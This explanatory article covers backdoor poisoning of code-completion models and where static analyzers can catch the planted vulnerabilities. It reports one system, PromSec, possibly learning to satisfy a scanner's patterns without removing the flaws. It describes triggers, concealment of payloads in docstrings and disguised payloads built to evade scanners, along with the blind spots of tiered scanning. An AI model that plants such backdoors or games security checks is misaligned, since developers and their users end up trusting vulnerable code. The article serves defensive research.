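# Scanning generated code for vulnerabilities planted by poisoned code-completion models

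## What does a poisoned code-completion model do, and where can its output be checked?

A code-completion model is a language model that suggests how to continue a program while a developer is writing it. The editor sends the model a code prompt, which is the unfinished code and the text around it. The model returns a completion, which may be the rest of a line or the whole body of a function. GitHub introduced Copilot, a commercial code-completion tool, in June 2021, and many others have followed.

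A code-completion model learns from code that its makers did not write and mostly have not read. In data poisoning, an attacker places tampered examples where collectors of training data will pick them up, and the trained model then misbehaves in contexts the attacker chose. The poisoned models considered here write ordinary code nearly all the time. When a trigger appears in the prompt (a comment, an import statement, or sometimes just a familiar kind of programming task), they suggest a payload, which is code containing a vulnerability. The attack succeeds only if the developer accepts the suggestion and the code reaches a running program, so a scanner, a second model or the developer could catch the vulnerability before then.

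### How a few files change a model

Makers of completion models usually train them in two stages. In pre-training, a large neural network processes a vast amount of text and code, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and an optimizer adjusts the network's parameters so that it gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. Fine-tuning repeats this process on a smaller dataset closer to the intended use. Salesforce built its public CodeGen models this way. It trained the first version on The Pile, a dataset of mostly natural language, then ran a second round of training on code in six programming languages and a third on only Python files from GitHub. A company that wants its own model can fine-tune one of these on code it has gathered.

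In both stages the optimizer minimizes the same quantity,

$$-\sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the $t$-th token of a file and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to it in view of everything before it. Poisoning works through the part to the right of the bar. Suppose that in a hundred or so files the same insecure call follows the same comment. The model can fit those files by raising the probability of that call after that comment. Wherever the comment is missing, tens of thousands of untouched files pull the other way, so the probability there stays low.

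An attacker doesn't have to break into anything to get such files into the collection. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker owns some public repositories and inflates their popularity ratings, and that the victim downloads code from them for fine-tuning.

The usual quality tests do little to reveal that a model has been poisoned. Perplexity measures a model's average uncertainty about the next token, and lower is better. After one pass through the training data, Yan and colleagues measured 2.90 for a cleanly fine-tuned model and 2.87 for its poisoned counterparts. Scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems, did not fall either. However, a poisoned model can also produce its payload without the trigger, and so affect people the attacker did not target. When the trigger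 was a comment, one of the study's payloads appeared in 2 of 400 completions for code prompts that lacked the trigger. When the trigger was an unrelated import statement, the payload appeared in 73 of 400, which fell to 15 after two more passes through the training data.

### Where the payload sits in the training data

Attacks on code completion began in 2021, when Schuster and colleagues poisoned two models, one based on GPT-2 and one called Pythia, to recommend ECB mode to programmers about to encrypt data. ECB encrypts each block of data separately with the same key, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, which reveals patterns in the original data. A programmer who does not know this sees a working call to a reputable encryption library.

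Their poison files contained the insecure code as plain executable code, which is easy for a defender to scan for. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the attack under the name SIMPLE and ran a Semgrep rule over the training files. Semgrep is a static analyzer, a program that looks for vulnerabilities in code without running it, and each rule describes a pattern that it uses to recognize one kind of vulnerability. The rule covers one of the insecure calls they used, and it found every SIMPLE poison file built around that call.

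They then designed two attacks to survive this kind of cleaning. COVERT moves the tampered example into a docstring, a block of documentation inside a Python file. Static analyzers generally skip documentation, but the model trains on it like any other text. TrojanPuzzle also leaves a telling part of the payload out of the training data, and the model learns to fill the gap with a word from the code prompt. This extra concealment made the attack succeed less often. On a 350-million-parameter model, averaged over four vulnerabilities and three passes of fine-tuning, at least one of ten completions contained the payload for 41.88% of code prompts under SIMPLE, 41.25% under COVERT and 20.42% under TrojanPuzzle. With fifty completions per prompt, the figures rose to 56.88%, 54.58% and 38.54%.

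The three attacks differ in their training data, but at generation time they all produce the complete payload, in live code, written in the usual form of the vulnerability. In tests by Yan and colleagues, static analysis and GPT-4 caught these plain payloads from all three attacks. To evade such checks on the completion, their own attack, CodeBreaker, trains the model on disguised payloads, which keep the insecure behavior but no longer look like the known vulnerability.

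### The experiment behind many of the later figures

Yan and colleagues collected about 1.08 million Python files from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars and used them to build a fine-tuning set of 80,000 files. Of these, 160 (0.2%) were part of the attack. Twenty were unaltered originals, included to show the model what to do without the trigger, and the other 140 were tampered copies, seven of each original, that carried a payload. The team fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model on the whole set for up to three passes.

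The test used 40 code prompts that the model had not seen. Each was a file cut off just before the security-relevant line, in one version with the trigger and one without. The model wrote ten completions for each version, or 400 per condition. A completion counted as a success only if its payload would work.

Attack success rate is the share of triggered cases in which the payload appears, and it depends heavily on whether each prompt or each completion counts as a case. After one pass, with a comment as the trigger, the SIMPLE attack succeeded on 22 of 40 prompts (55%), counting a prompt as a success if at least one of its ten completions was insecure. For the same model, 154 of the 400 individual completions (38.5%) were insecure. The study ran every test at three sampling temperatures, which control how varied the completions are, and reported the highest of the three rates. That rate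 is suitable for describing what an attack can achieve, but it overstates what a developer using one fixed temperature would encounter. The study also calls its attack success rate the "true positive rate", although no detector is involved.

The model is very small by present standards and the main experiments cover only Python, which limits what the results show about how often a current model would produce the payload. These limits matter little for whether a given piece of code gets past a given scanner, because the scanner's result does not depend on which model wrote the code.

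### Three vulnerabilities

Security researchers classify software flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered catalog. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) distinguishes CWE numbers, which identify types of weakness such as SQL injection (CWE-89), from CVE numbers, which each identify one disclosed flaw in a particular product or codebase. Three weaknesses from the experiments of Yan and colleagues serve as running examples.

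**Templates without escaping (CWE-79).** A web application builds pages by inserting data into a template. If a visitor enters a script as a username, the page should display it as text. Escaping ensures this by replacing the characters that would make a browser run the script. In Flask, a Python web framework, the standard function for HTML templates escapes automatically. Jinja2, the template engine Flask uses, does not escape by default when a programmer calls it directly. The payload is that direct call. It produces the same page as Flask's function in ordinary tests, but it lets an attacker's script run in other visitors' browsers, where the script can steal their cookies.

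**Disabled certificate checks (CWE-295).** When a program opens an encrypted connection, it checks the server's certificate to confirm that it has reached the intended server. The Python library `requests` lets a programmer turn this check off with one argument, `verify=False`. Data still travels over an encrypted connection, but anyone who can intercept the traffic can pose as the server.

**A server on every network interface (CWE-200).** A test server that listens on the local address accepts connections only from programs on the same machine. If it listens on 0.0.0.0, it accepts connections on every network interface, so other computers can reach it unless a firewall blocks them. CWE-200 covers exposing information to people who should not have it.

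A later study of how to trace planted code used the same three patterns, and Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* (2026) cautioned that they also appear often in benign code. For example, a public web server in a container may legitimately listen on every interface. The warning applies less to the template example, because that exact call is rare. Aghakhani and colleagues found it seven times in 18,310 repositories, and they say this rarity made it harder for their attacks to teach the call to the model.

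### How realistic the threat is

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs a nearly constant number of poisoned documents as models and their training data grow, rather than the fixed percentage previously assumed, which would be an impossible quantity for a large model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean data. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed, and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The same was true in fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples largely determined success even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

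Those 250 documents trained models to emit gibberish after a trigger phrase. Writing a specific, working vulnerability in a suitable place is harder to learn, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether harder behaviors need more examples. They also did not test whether the behavior survives the further training that companies give a model before release. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a planted behavior. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could install a complex policy in a frontier model.

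Evidence on insecure code specifically comes mostly from fine-tuning, and the number of samples used varies widely. Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer who also works for the scanner company Semgrep, got an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to write code open to remote takeover after ten poisoned examples, in about an hour and for under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. This is a press account of one demonstration by an employee of a company with a stake in the subject, so it deserves less weight than a published measurement. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used between 13,638 and 32,706 training samples for each weakness. Its attacker fine-tunes a whole model and publishes it as a secure one, so needing many poisoned samples is little obstacle.

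*Poison with Style* adds a trigger that victims supply without knowing it, the formatting style of their code. Of the popular Python repositories examined in the paper, 68% enforce a style, so a developer on such a project would set off the matching trigger without typing anything unusual. A 32-billion-parameter model poisoned this way wrote code with improper input validation (CWE-20) in up to 95% of triggered cases. Microsoft's security staff also take the publication of a bad model seriously. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as ways to run malicious code through coding agents.

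In all of these insecure-code experiments, the researchers acted as the attackers. The closest report on a model released by a company is CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from China, 50 coding tasks under 121 variations of the standing instructions, five times each. Without any added context, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% contained severe vulnerabilities, although Tibet is irrelevant to the tasks.

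CrowdStrike did not show that this trigger-like behavior came from deliberate poisoning, and it considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It tentatively suggests that training toward official political values may have had the side effect of associating certain names with negative behavior in general. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 27.2% rate is 68 of 250 responses for one variation picked out from 121, and another language model did the scoring (it agreed with a human annotator on 91% of a sample of 85). *SecDrift* (2026) varied the sector named in the prompt and found consistent differences between models, but no comparably consistent effect of sector. Among the models that reliably returned code, rates of insecure code ranged from 11.6% to 16.1%. The study can neither confirm nor refute CrowdStrike's finding, because DeepSeek R1 returned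 code for only 43% of the study's prompts.

Laboratory experiments have firmly established that code-completion models can be poisoned to suggest vulnerable code, and the attack appears to require few resources. The one striking case in a released model has an innocent explanation that nobody has ruled out. For someone deciding whether to accept a completion, whether a vulnerability was planted matters less than it might seem, because an accidental one does the same damage.

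### Four places to check

The training data is the earliest place to check. Whoever fine-tunes a model can first scan the files and discard suspicious ones. A single rule was enough against the SIMPLE version of the template attack, but attackers can respond with COVERT or TrojanPuzzle, or disguise a payload so that it passes the scan even in live code.

A defender can also examine the finished model by searching its parameters for planted behavior or trying many prompts to trigger it. This is hard because the misbehavior appears only under conditions the defender does not know. Souly and colleagues note that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor for this reason.

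The next place to check is the completion itself, after the model writes it and before the developer accepts it. The payload must be present at this point for the attack to work, and the defender can look for it without knowing how it got there. The check also covers attacks that do not alter the model, such as the poisoned reference documents that Gadey and colleagues used to steer models. However, the checker has only a fragment to analyze, which may be in a file that does not yet parse, and it must finish before the developer loses patience.

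The last place to check the output is the commit, when a developer records a change in the project's shared history. By then the file is usually complete and the rest of the project is available, so slower, more thorough analysis is possible. But the suggested code is also mixed with the developer's own, and may already have run on the developer's machine.

A company that buys access to a closed model can often check only the completion and the commit. The seller does not hand over the training files or the parameters, so the company can test the model itself only by sending prompts and reading the answers. Customers who download an open-weight model can also inspect the parameters, though they may know no more about the original training data. An organization that fine-tunes on code it collected itself can check in the most places, and this is the kind of victim Yan and colleagues had in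 mind.

### How to measure detection

A detector, whether program, model or person, either flags a completion or lets it through. Recall is the share of vulnerable completions that it flags. The pass rate is the share of payloads that it fails to flag, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless completions that it flags by mistake:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{vulnerable, flagged}}{\text{all vulnerable}},\qquad \text{pass rate}=\frac{\text{payloads, not flagged}}{\text{all payloads}},\qquad \text{false positive rate}=\frac{\text{harmless, flagged}}{\text{all harmless}}.$$

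The pass rate is one minus recall on a test set whose only vulnerable completions are payloads. If the set also contains accidental vulnerabilities, the two figures can differ greatly, because a detector may do well on accidental vulnerabilities and poorly on disguised ones. Researchers must also define what counts as a flag. Yan and colleagues checked whether the rule that fired on the original code still fires on the rewritten version, and separately tested whether the tool raises any alert at all.

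The risk that remains after scanning depends on both the attack and the detector. If the payload appears in 38.5% of triggered completions, as with SIMPLE above, and the detector misses 10% of those payloads, then about 3.9% of triggered completions contain an undetected payload. Multiplying the two rates is valid only when the attack success rate counts completions rather than prompts, because a prompt with several insecure completions still counts as a success for the attacker unless the detector catches all of them.

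Because payloads are rare, most of a detector's alerts can be false even when its false positive rate is low. In a hypothetical case where one completion in a thousand contains a payload, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate would flag 9 of the 10 payloads in 10,000 completions, along with about 500 harmless completions. A developer who investigated every alert would find a payload in about one of every 57.

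## How does a static analyzer inspect a completion before the developer accepts it?

A static analyzer does not run the code, so it can check a completion as soon as the model has written it, without test inputs or a working copy of the program. The editor or a backend service combines the completion with the existing code in the file, and a parser turns the result into a syntax tree. The analyzer then applies its rules to the tree. If a rule matches, the editor can block the completion, show it with a warning or ask the model for another.

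### From text to syntax tree

The simplest completions are inserted at the cursor, but newer editors also suggest edits that change several lines or files at once. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines how Visual Studio Code with GitHub Copilot and the Zed editor do this. The model rewrites a marked region, and the editor compares the result with the original to find the lines to insert, delete or replace. A deletion can introduce a vulnerability, for instance by removing the line that checks a user's input. The suggested text may then contain nothing wrong, so the analyzer must scan the file as it would stand after the edit to find the problem.

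The parser groups the characters of the file into the units of the programming language. The call that disables certificate checks, `requests.get(url, verify=False)`, becomes a small tree:

```
call
  function: requests.get
  argument: url
  keyword argument: verify
    value: False
```

A rule written for the tree matches this call regardless of spacing or line breaks. A rule written for the raw text is less reliable. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (2024) gives three rules for `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking that the destination has room for it. One is a regular expression, a pattern of characters, that requires an opening parenthesis directly after the function's name. It misses a call with a space there, and it also matches a mention of the call inside a comment. The other two, written for the analyzers Weggli and Semgrep,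 match the call itself regardless of layout.

### What information a rule needs

Yan and colleagues studied how Semgrep detects 247 vulnerabilities and sorted its methods into string matching, constant analysis and dataflow analysis. Each of the three running examples falls into a different group.

The rule against listening on every network interface uses string matching. It looks for a call to `bind` with the address `'0.0.0.0'` and requires no information from outside that call. However, its list of strings has to be complete. An empty string also makes a Python server listen on every interface, although Yan and colleagues counted only `'0.0.0.0'` as a vulnerability in their experiment. They also classed the rule against MD5, an outdated hash function, as string matching. Such rules are quick to run and easy to write, but they don't account for context. The `bind` rule flags the call whether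 or not a firewall protects the server.

Detecting disabled certificate checks requires constant analysis because the vulnerability depends on the value of one argument. A rule that looked only for the argument `verify` would also flag `verify=True`, which is safe, and one that looked only for `False` would flag many unrelated settings. In Semgrep's notation, the pattern is roughly `requests.get(..., verify=False, ...)`, where the dots stand for any other arguments. When the code passes a variable instead, the analyzer can work out its value if the same file sets it to `False` a few lines earlier, but not if the program reads it from a configuration file at startup. Other constant-analysis rules check whether a web application has debugging mode on or a cryptographic key is too short.

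The template example requires dataflow analysis, in which the analyzer follows a value from where the program creates it to where the program uses it. The suspicious call is to `render`, but many Python libraries have a method with that name. To recognize the vulnerability, the analyzer has to establish that the object whose `render` method is called came from Jinja2's template class. This requires checking an import at the top of the file and perhaps an assignment several lines before the call.

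A more thorough form, taint analysis, also tracks data that an attacker might control. The analyzer marks data at each source, where outside input enters the program, and carries the mark along when the program copies the data or combines it with other data. It raises an alert if marked data can reach a sink, an operation where such data would be dangerous, without first passing through a sanitizer that makes it safe. For SQL injection, the source might be a web form and the sink a database query. In the template example, taint analysis could distinguish a page that displays a visitor's username from a script that uses Jinja2 to fill in a configuration file with fixed values, where HTML escaping would only corrupt the output.

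Analyzers differ in how far they can follow data. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) contrasts Semgrep with CodeQL, GitHub's analyzer. Semgrep's rules follow the syntax of the source code, while CodeQL stores the code in a relational database and tracks data across functions. A CodeQL rule is a query to that database, such as a search for all calls that have a certain property and receive data from a certain place.

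A static analyzer can catch only the vulnerabilities it has rules for. Yan and colleagues compared five tools on 15 vulnerabilities. Bandit, an open-source analyzer for Python, had no rule for five of them. Among the commercial tools, Snyk Code lacked rules for three and SonarCloud for two. Semgrep and CodeQL had rules for all 15, but the researchers had chosen the 15 from vulnerabilities that Semgrep detects, so Semgrep was bound to cover them all. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) set out to test for 25 prominent CWEs and found that CodeQL covered only some of them.

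Some flaws are hard to write a rule for. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* gives a missing authorization check as one example. If a page shows salaries to anyone who asks, every line of its code may be correct, so the analyzer would need a specification of who is allowed to see the page to detect the flaw.

### When the code is incomplete

Completions are harder to analyze than finished files because some of the information a rule needs may not exist yet. For example, the code may stop too early. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, the model could write at most 128 tokens at a time. With one of their longer disguised payloads, 44 of 1,007 completions that contained payload code broke off before the payload ended, often because of this limit. If the developer continues from there, the next completion may supply the rest, and a scanner that checks each completion separately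 would never examine the two parts together.

Unfinished code is also hard to parse. An unclosed bracket or a function without a body is a syntax error, and some analyzers handle such errors better than others.

| Method | What it needs | Unfinished code |
|---|---|---|
| Regular expression | Any piece of text | Makes no difference, provided the telling characters are present |
| Semgrep | One file | Can often analyze the rest of a file that contains an error, but may miss the broken part |
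| Bandit | One Python file | Skips a file that Python cannot parse |
| CodeQL | A folder of source files, from which it builds a database; for some compiled languages also a working build | Poorly suited to code that changes with every keystroke |

CodeQL can analyze fragments if they are first gathered into a database. *Security of LLM-generated Code* built one database for each language model it tested, containing all the snippets that model had written. That works for a study but would be a roundabout way to check a single line in an editor. GitHub has removed one obstacle by letting CodeQL analyze C and C++ without a build.

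Even a completion that parses may lack the information needed to tell whether it is dangerous. If the file begins with `from jinja2 import Template`, the completion may contain only the name `Template`, which the scanner cannot identify without the import. A completion that runs a database query may use a variable that the developer set thirty lines earlier. Scanning the completion together with its file solves both problems, provided the file contains the import and shows where the variable's value came from.

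Sometimes whether a completion is vulnerable depends on code that is in another file or has not been written yet. Suppose the model suggests a function that runs whatever query text it receives. The function is harmless while every caller passes a fixed query, but it allows SQL injection once a caller passes it a visitor's input. When the model suggests the function, there may be no callers to inspect. The analyzer can either flag every function of this kind, which raises many false alarms, or report nothing and rely on a later scan.

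Modern editors already collect much of the missing context. Lyu and colleagues found that the editors they examined use a language server, a background program that indexes the project, to get the code surrounding the cursor, definitions from other files and current error messages. The editors add this material to the model's prompt to get better suggestions. A scanner in the same editor could use it too, though this would take some extra time.

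### What happens after a match

Blocking is the simplest response, but it also stops code that a developer wants. Among 4,019 Python files from GitHub that call `requests.get`, Yan and colleagues found 427 that disable the certificate check. Some of those programmers presumably had a reason, such as a test server with a self-signed certificate. A warning leaves the decision to the developer, but it works only if the developer reads it. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes CodeShield, the company's scanner for code written by language models, which lets its operator configure how it intercepts insecure code.

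The software can also return the finding to the model and ask for a corrected version. *LLM Security Guard for Code* (2024) describes an early system that did this with a Llama 2 model and the analyzers Semgrep and Weggli. Its users set the maximum number of correction rounds. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), from Meta, describes a similar case. A coding agent, a model that carries out programming tasks by itself, has to add a filter for email addresses to a program. It copies a popular but insecure example from the web that pastes the user's input straight into an SQL query. CodeShield scans the change and rejects it. The agent tries again, and CodeShield accepts the change once the query keeps the input separate from the command.

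The error in that example is an honest one, and the agent has no tendency to repeat it. A poisoned model is a less promising candidate for a second attempt, because the trigger is usually still in the prompt. Retrying can even raise the risk. Let $h$ be the share of completions that are harmless, $f$ the share with a payload that the scanner flags and $u$ the share with a payload that it misses. If the software discards flagged completions and draws new ones until something passes, the share of accepted code that contains a payload is

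$$\frac{u}{h+u},$$

which is larger than $u$ whenever the scanner flags anything. In the earlier example with the SIMPLE attack, $h$ was 61.5% and $u$ about 3.9%. With unlimited retries, 5.9% of the accepted completions would contain one. The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent and that the scanner never flags harmless code. It also leaves out the effect of telling the model which rule fired, which could lead it to a real repair or merely to code that the rule no longer matches. A cautious design would limit the number of attempts and show the developer that an earlier one failed.

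### Scanning in the editor

A scanner that runs before every suggestion has to be fast, and CodeShield is designed for speed. Meta recommends it on the Python Package Index (PyPI) for coding assistants in editors and for programming chatbots. It combines regular expressions with Semgrep rules and covers more than 50 CWEs, in seven programming languages according to *LlamaFirewall* and eight according to Meta's *CodeShield* documentation.

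CodeShield scans code in two tiers. The first uses lightweight patterns and takes about 60 milliseconds. Suspicious code then goes to a more comprehensive analysis, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average. In Meta's internal use, the first tier was enough for about 90% of inputs, typically in less than 70 milliseconds overall, while the remaining 10% could take more than 300. Meta reported these figures itself, and they depend on its hardware and the code it scans, but at these speeds rule-based scanning can run after the model generates code and before the developer sees it.

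The scanner saves time by sending only code that the first tier flags to the second, so a payload that matches none of the quick patterns never receives the deeper analysis. The second tier can correct the first tier's false alarms but not its omissions. Meta acknowledges in *LlamaFirewall* that CodeShield may miss vulnerabilities that depend on context, and in the company's own test it flagged 79% of insecure completions. These limits are hard to reconcile with the paper's claim, at the end of the email example, that unsafe code never gets in.

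In 2023 GitHub introduced another method for checking the suggestions that Copilot shows while a developer types, a filter in which a language model approximates the behavior of static analyzers. The model can judge code fragments because it does not need a complete syntax tree. GitHub described it as incredibly fast but gave no figure. The filter replaced blocked suggestions with alternatives. GitHub said it targeted problems including hardcoded credentials (passwords or keys written into the code), SQL injection, and path injection, in which a user's input determines which file the program opens. None of the three running examples is on that list, though GitHub did not present it as complete.

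GitHub has explained in its Trust Center that the filter acts after the model generates a suggestion and before the user receives it. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions still lists a filter that blocks insecure code, but does not give its latency or describe its current method. Outsiders therefore have little basis for comparing this filter with CodeShield or predicting how either would treat a particular payload. GitHub also tells users to review every suggestion before accepting it.

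### Scanning at the commit or pull request

When a repository has CodeQL scanning switched on, GitHub runs it on new commits, on pull requests (proposals to merge changes into a project) and at regular intervals. By then the imports are in place, the functions usually have callers, and CodeQL can follow data between files. The periodic scan can also catch code that a later change elsewhere made dangerous.

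How long this takes depends on the project. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) explains that administrators can turn off individual checks, for example when CodeQL takes a long time on a project. The following month, *Copilot cloud agent’s validation tools are now 20% faster* (2026) announced that several checks now run in parallel. GitHub gave the time saved only as a percentage, so it cannot be compared with CodeShield's scan time, which is given in milliseconds.

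Slow analysis is less of a problem with coding agents than with inline suggestions, which developers wait for as they type. An agent works in the background and delivers a whole pull request, so the analysis can finish before anyone has to accept the code. GitHub has built its strongest checks around this kind of work. By default, Copilot's cloud agent runs CodeQL on the code it has written, compares new dependencies (outside packages that the code relies on) with a database of known problems, and searches for exposed passwords and keys. Copilot also reviews the code separately. The agent tries to fix any problems found before it completes the pull request. GitHub then requires a person to review and merge the pull request, and the person who assigned the task cannot approve it.

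In 2026, GitHub extended its CodeQL, dependency and secret checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). GitHub reports that the checks have prevented hundreds of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. It does not report how many they missed or how many alerts were false, so we can't tell from this number how well the checks work.

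Other companies offer scanners that an agent can call as a tool. GitGuardian's *Shifting Security Left for AI Agents* explains how to connect the company's security scanner to GitHub's coding agent through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving language models access to outside programs. The agent can then scan its code before committing it. The tool searches for secrets such as passwords and keys, so it would find none of the three running examples. Even with broader rules, a scan that runs only when the model calls the tool would depend on the same model whose output is in doubt. A check that the platform runs on every change does not have this problem.

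## How many undisguised payloads do static analyzers catch?

Existing scanners appear to catch a well-known vulnerability every time when a poisoned model writes it in its usual form. Yan and colleagues ran the three earlier attacks, SIMPLE, COVERT and TrojanPuzzle, on each of the three running examples. With a comment as the trigger, SIMPLE produced up to 162 insecure completions out of 400 for the template vulnerability, 199 for the disabled certificate check and 231 for the server listening on every network interface. COVERT's highest counts were 32, 175 and 172, and TrojanPuzzle's were 45, 191 and 9. The researchers report that their detectors flagged all of these completions. They also repeated the template experiment with the revised attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues released in 2024, whose trigger is a kind of programming task rather than a fixed phrase, and the detectors again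 caught every plain payload.

### A test of three patterns

The paper reports this result for static analysis and GPT-4 combined, without separate counts, so a payload that only GPT-4 detected would still count. This probably makes little difference for these three vulnerabilities, because all five analyzers in the study had a rule for each one, and the paper states that static analysis can always detect the template payload.

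The completions also varied very little. A rule that matches `verify=False` in one completion will normally match it in the other 198, so the experiment tested three patterns rather than hundreds of separate cases. The result shows that a rule works when the code contains what the rule describes, but it provides little evidence about vulnerabilities in general.

In the experiment behind TrojanPuzzle's count of 9, the poisoned model usually wrote the address 0.0.0.0 without quotation marks, which is a syntax error in Python. Counting these malformed completions would raise the figure to 113. Yan and colleagues left them out because the code does not run, but a developer could fix it in seconds by adding the quotation marks. Bandit skips files with syntax errors, so it could not have flagged the completion when the model suggested it. It could do so only if it scanned the file again after the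 correction, for example at the commit.

### Recall on other generated code

To learn how far the favorable result extends, researchers need a varied set of generated code in which they already know what is vulnerable. They can then measure recall, and also precision, the share of flagged code that really is vulnerable:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{vulnerable, flagged}}{\text{all flagged}}.$$

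*Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023) compared alerts from Meta's Insecure Code Detector, the analyzer on which Meta later based CodeShield, with researchers' manual labels for 50 completions in each programming language. The detector's precision was 96% and its recall was 79%, the same recall that Meta reports for CodeShield. Recall would probably be lower on other code, because the completions came from Meta's own test cases, which target insecure practices that the detector has rules for. Meta considered the detector accurate enough to estimate a model's overall tendency to write insecure code, but stopping individual payloads is more demanding because an attacker may need only one to get through.

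Labeling by hand is slow. Reviewers for *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (2026) labeled 1,080 samples, and each label covered only the one weakness the task was designed to elicit. Other studies use an automatic test instead of a human reviewer.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* used several such tests and considered only programs that worked. On BaxBench, which tests each finished web application by trying to exploit it, Semgrep flagged 32.4% of the exploitable applications written by DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. On another benchmark, RiskyPy, recall was between 80.0% and 93.8%. RiskyPy's tasks were chosen because analyzers flag their solutions, and a language model decided which programs were insecure. A plain payload of a familiar kind resembles the RiskyPy tasks, so a scanner may do well on it. If the attacker can choose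 any vulnerability, the BaxBench figure is a better guide.

Even 32.4% may be too high, because the study compares verdicts on whole programs. An alert about one line counts as a detection even if the exploit used another. The study describes its recall figures as an optimistic upper bound.

The study also found that a flagged program was barely more likely to be insecure than one picked at random from the set. Meta reported 96% precision, but the two studies define insecurity differently. A person may label code insecure because it uses an outdated hash function, whereas an exploit test counts it only if the attack works in that application. Precision also depends on how common vulnerabilities are in the test set, so neither figure predicts how many alerts will be false in everyday use.

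How secure code appears depends heavily on the analyzer. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) reports security scores from three static analyzers for the same generated code: 98.8% from CodeQL, 74.8% from Bandit and 65.4% from Bearer. These scores alone do not show which tool was most accurate.

### Secure code and broken code

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) conclude in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* that static analyzers overestimate the security of generated code by a factor of 7 to 21. They tested three methods for making language models write safer code, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts altered to undermine the protection, but did not study a poisoned model. SVEN steers a model with a learned prefix, while SafeCoder fine-tunes it on examples of secure code. PromSec has GPT-3.5 Turbo write code, looks for vulnerabilities, and keeps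 revising the prompt until it finds none or reaches a limit.

The tasks came from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark with unit tests that check whether the code works and whether it is secure. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the researchers used 67 completion tasks and drew ten samples per task. They also ran CodeQL and Bandit on the results. The table shows results for ordinary prompts, as percentages of the expected outputs. In the remaining cases, SVEN and SafeCoder produced no output.

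| Method | Passed the tests | Ran but failed a test | Did not run properly | CodeQL alert | Bandit alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 5.8 | 27.6 | 46.0 | 13.1 | 18.2 |
| SafeCoder | 3.0 | 33.4 | 37.0 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| PromSec | 13.3 | 26.7 | 60.0 | 1.5 | 19.3 |

The factor of 7 comes from PromSec. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's outputs secure, but only 13.3% passed the tests. Much of this difference comes from broken code, which can fail the tests without being vulnerable. One output, for example, crashed because it treated a web request as a Python dictionary, and CodeQL and Bandit correctly reported no vulnerability in it. An undisguised payload has to work to be useful to the attacker, so the factor of 7 to 21 does not measure how often scanners miss payloads.

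The column for code that ran but failed a test is more informative. If all of these failures were security failures and every alert fell on one of them, CodeQL's recall would be 47% for SVEN, 26% for SafeCoder and 6% for PromSec, and Bandit's would be 66%, 56% and 72%. These estimates are rough because some of the code probably failed for reasons unrelated to security, in which case true recall could be higher, and some alerts probably fell on other code, which would make it lower. Still, CodeQL's result for PromSec is hard to explain unless it missed many vulnerabilities.

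Tessa and colleagues then altered the prompts. One change reversed security advice in the comments, so that a reminder to validate input became an instruction not to. CodeQL then classified 99.4% of PromSec's outputs as secure, but 3.1% passed the unit tests and 70.8% did not run properly. When the researchers rewrote the comments as a beginner's informal questions, CodeQL classified 99.6% as secure, and 4.8% passed the tests. The paper also gives combined figures for code that passes every analyzer and the unit tests. Several exceed the share that passed the unit tests, which is impossible if the code must pass every check, so the separate results are more reliable.

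PromSec keeps revising code until a scanner finds nothing. When Tessa and colleagues padded its input with code that never runs, its security rate, as judged by Bandit alone, rose from 88% to 98%, although such padding doesn't make a program safer. They suggest that the padding led to more rounds of repair, but they also suspect that PromSec may have learned to satisfy the analyzer's patterns without removing the underlying problems.

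One of SVEN's outputs may show why CodeQL raises so few alerts on generated code. The output is a function that decodes a login token with `pickle`, a Python module that can execute code hidden in the data it loads. Bandit flagged the function, but CodeQL did not. Bandit only needs to find a call to the module, while CodeQL typically has to trace outside input to that call. In this snippet the token is an ordinary function argument, and no caller shows that it comes from a web request.

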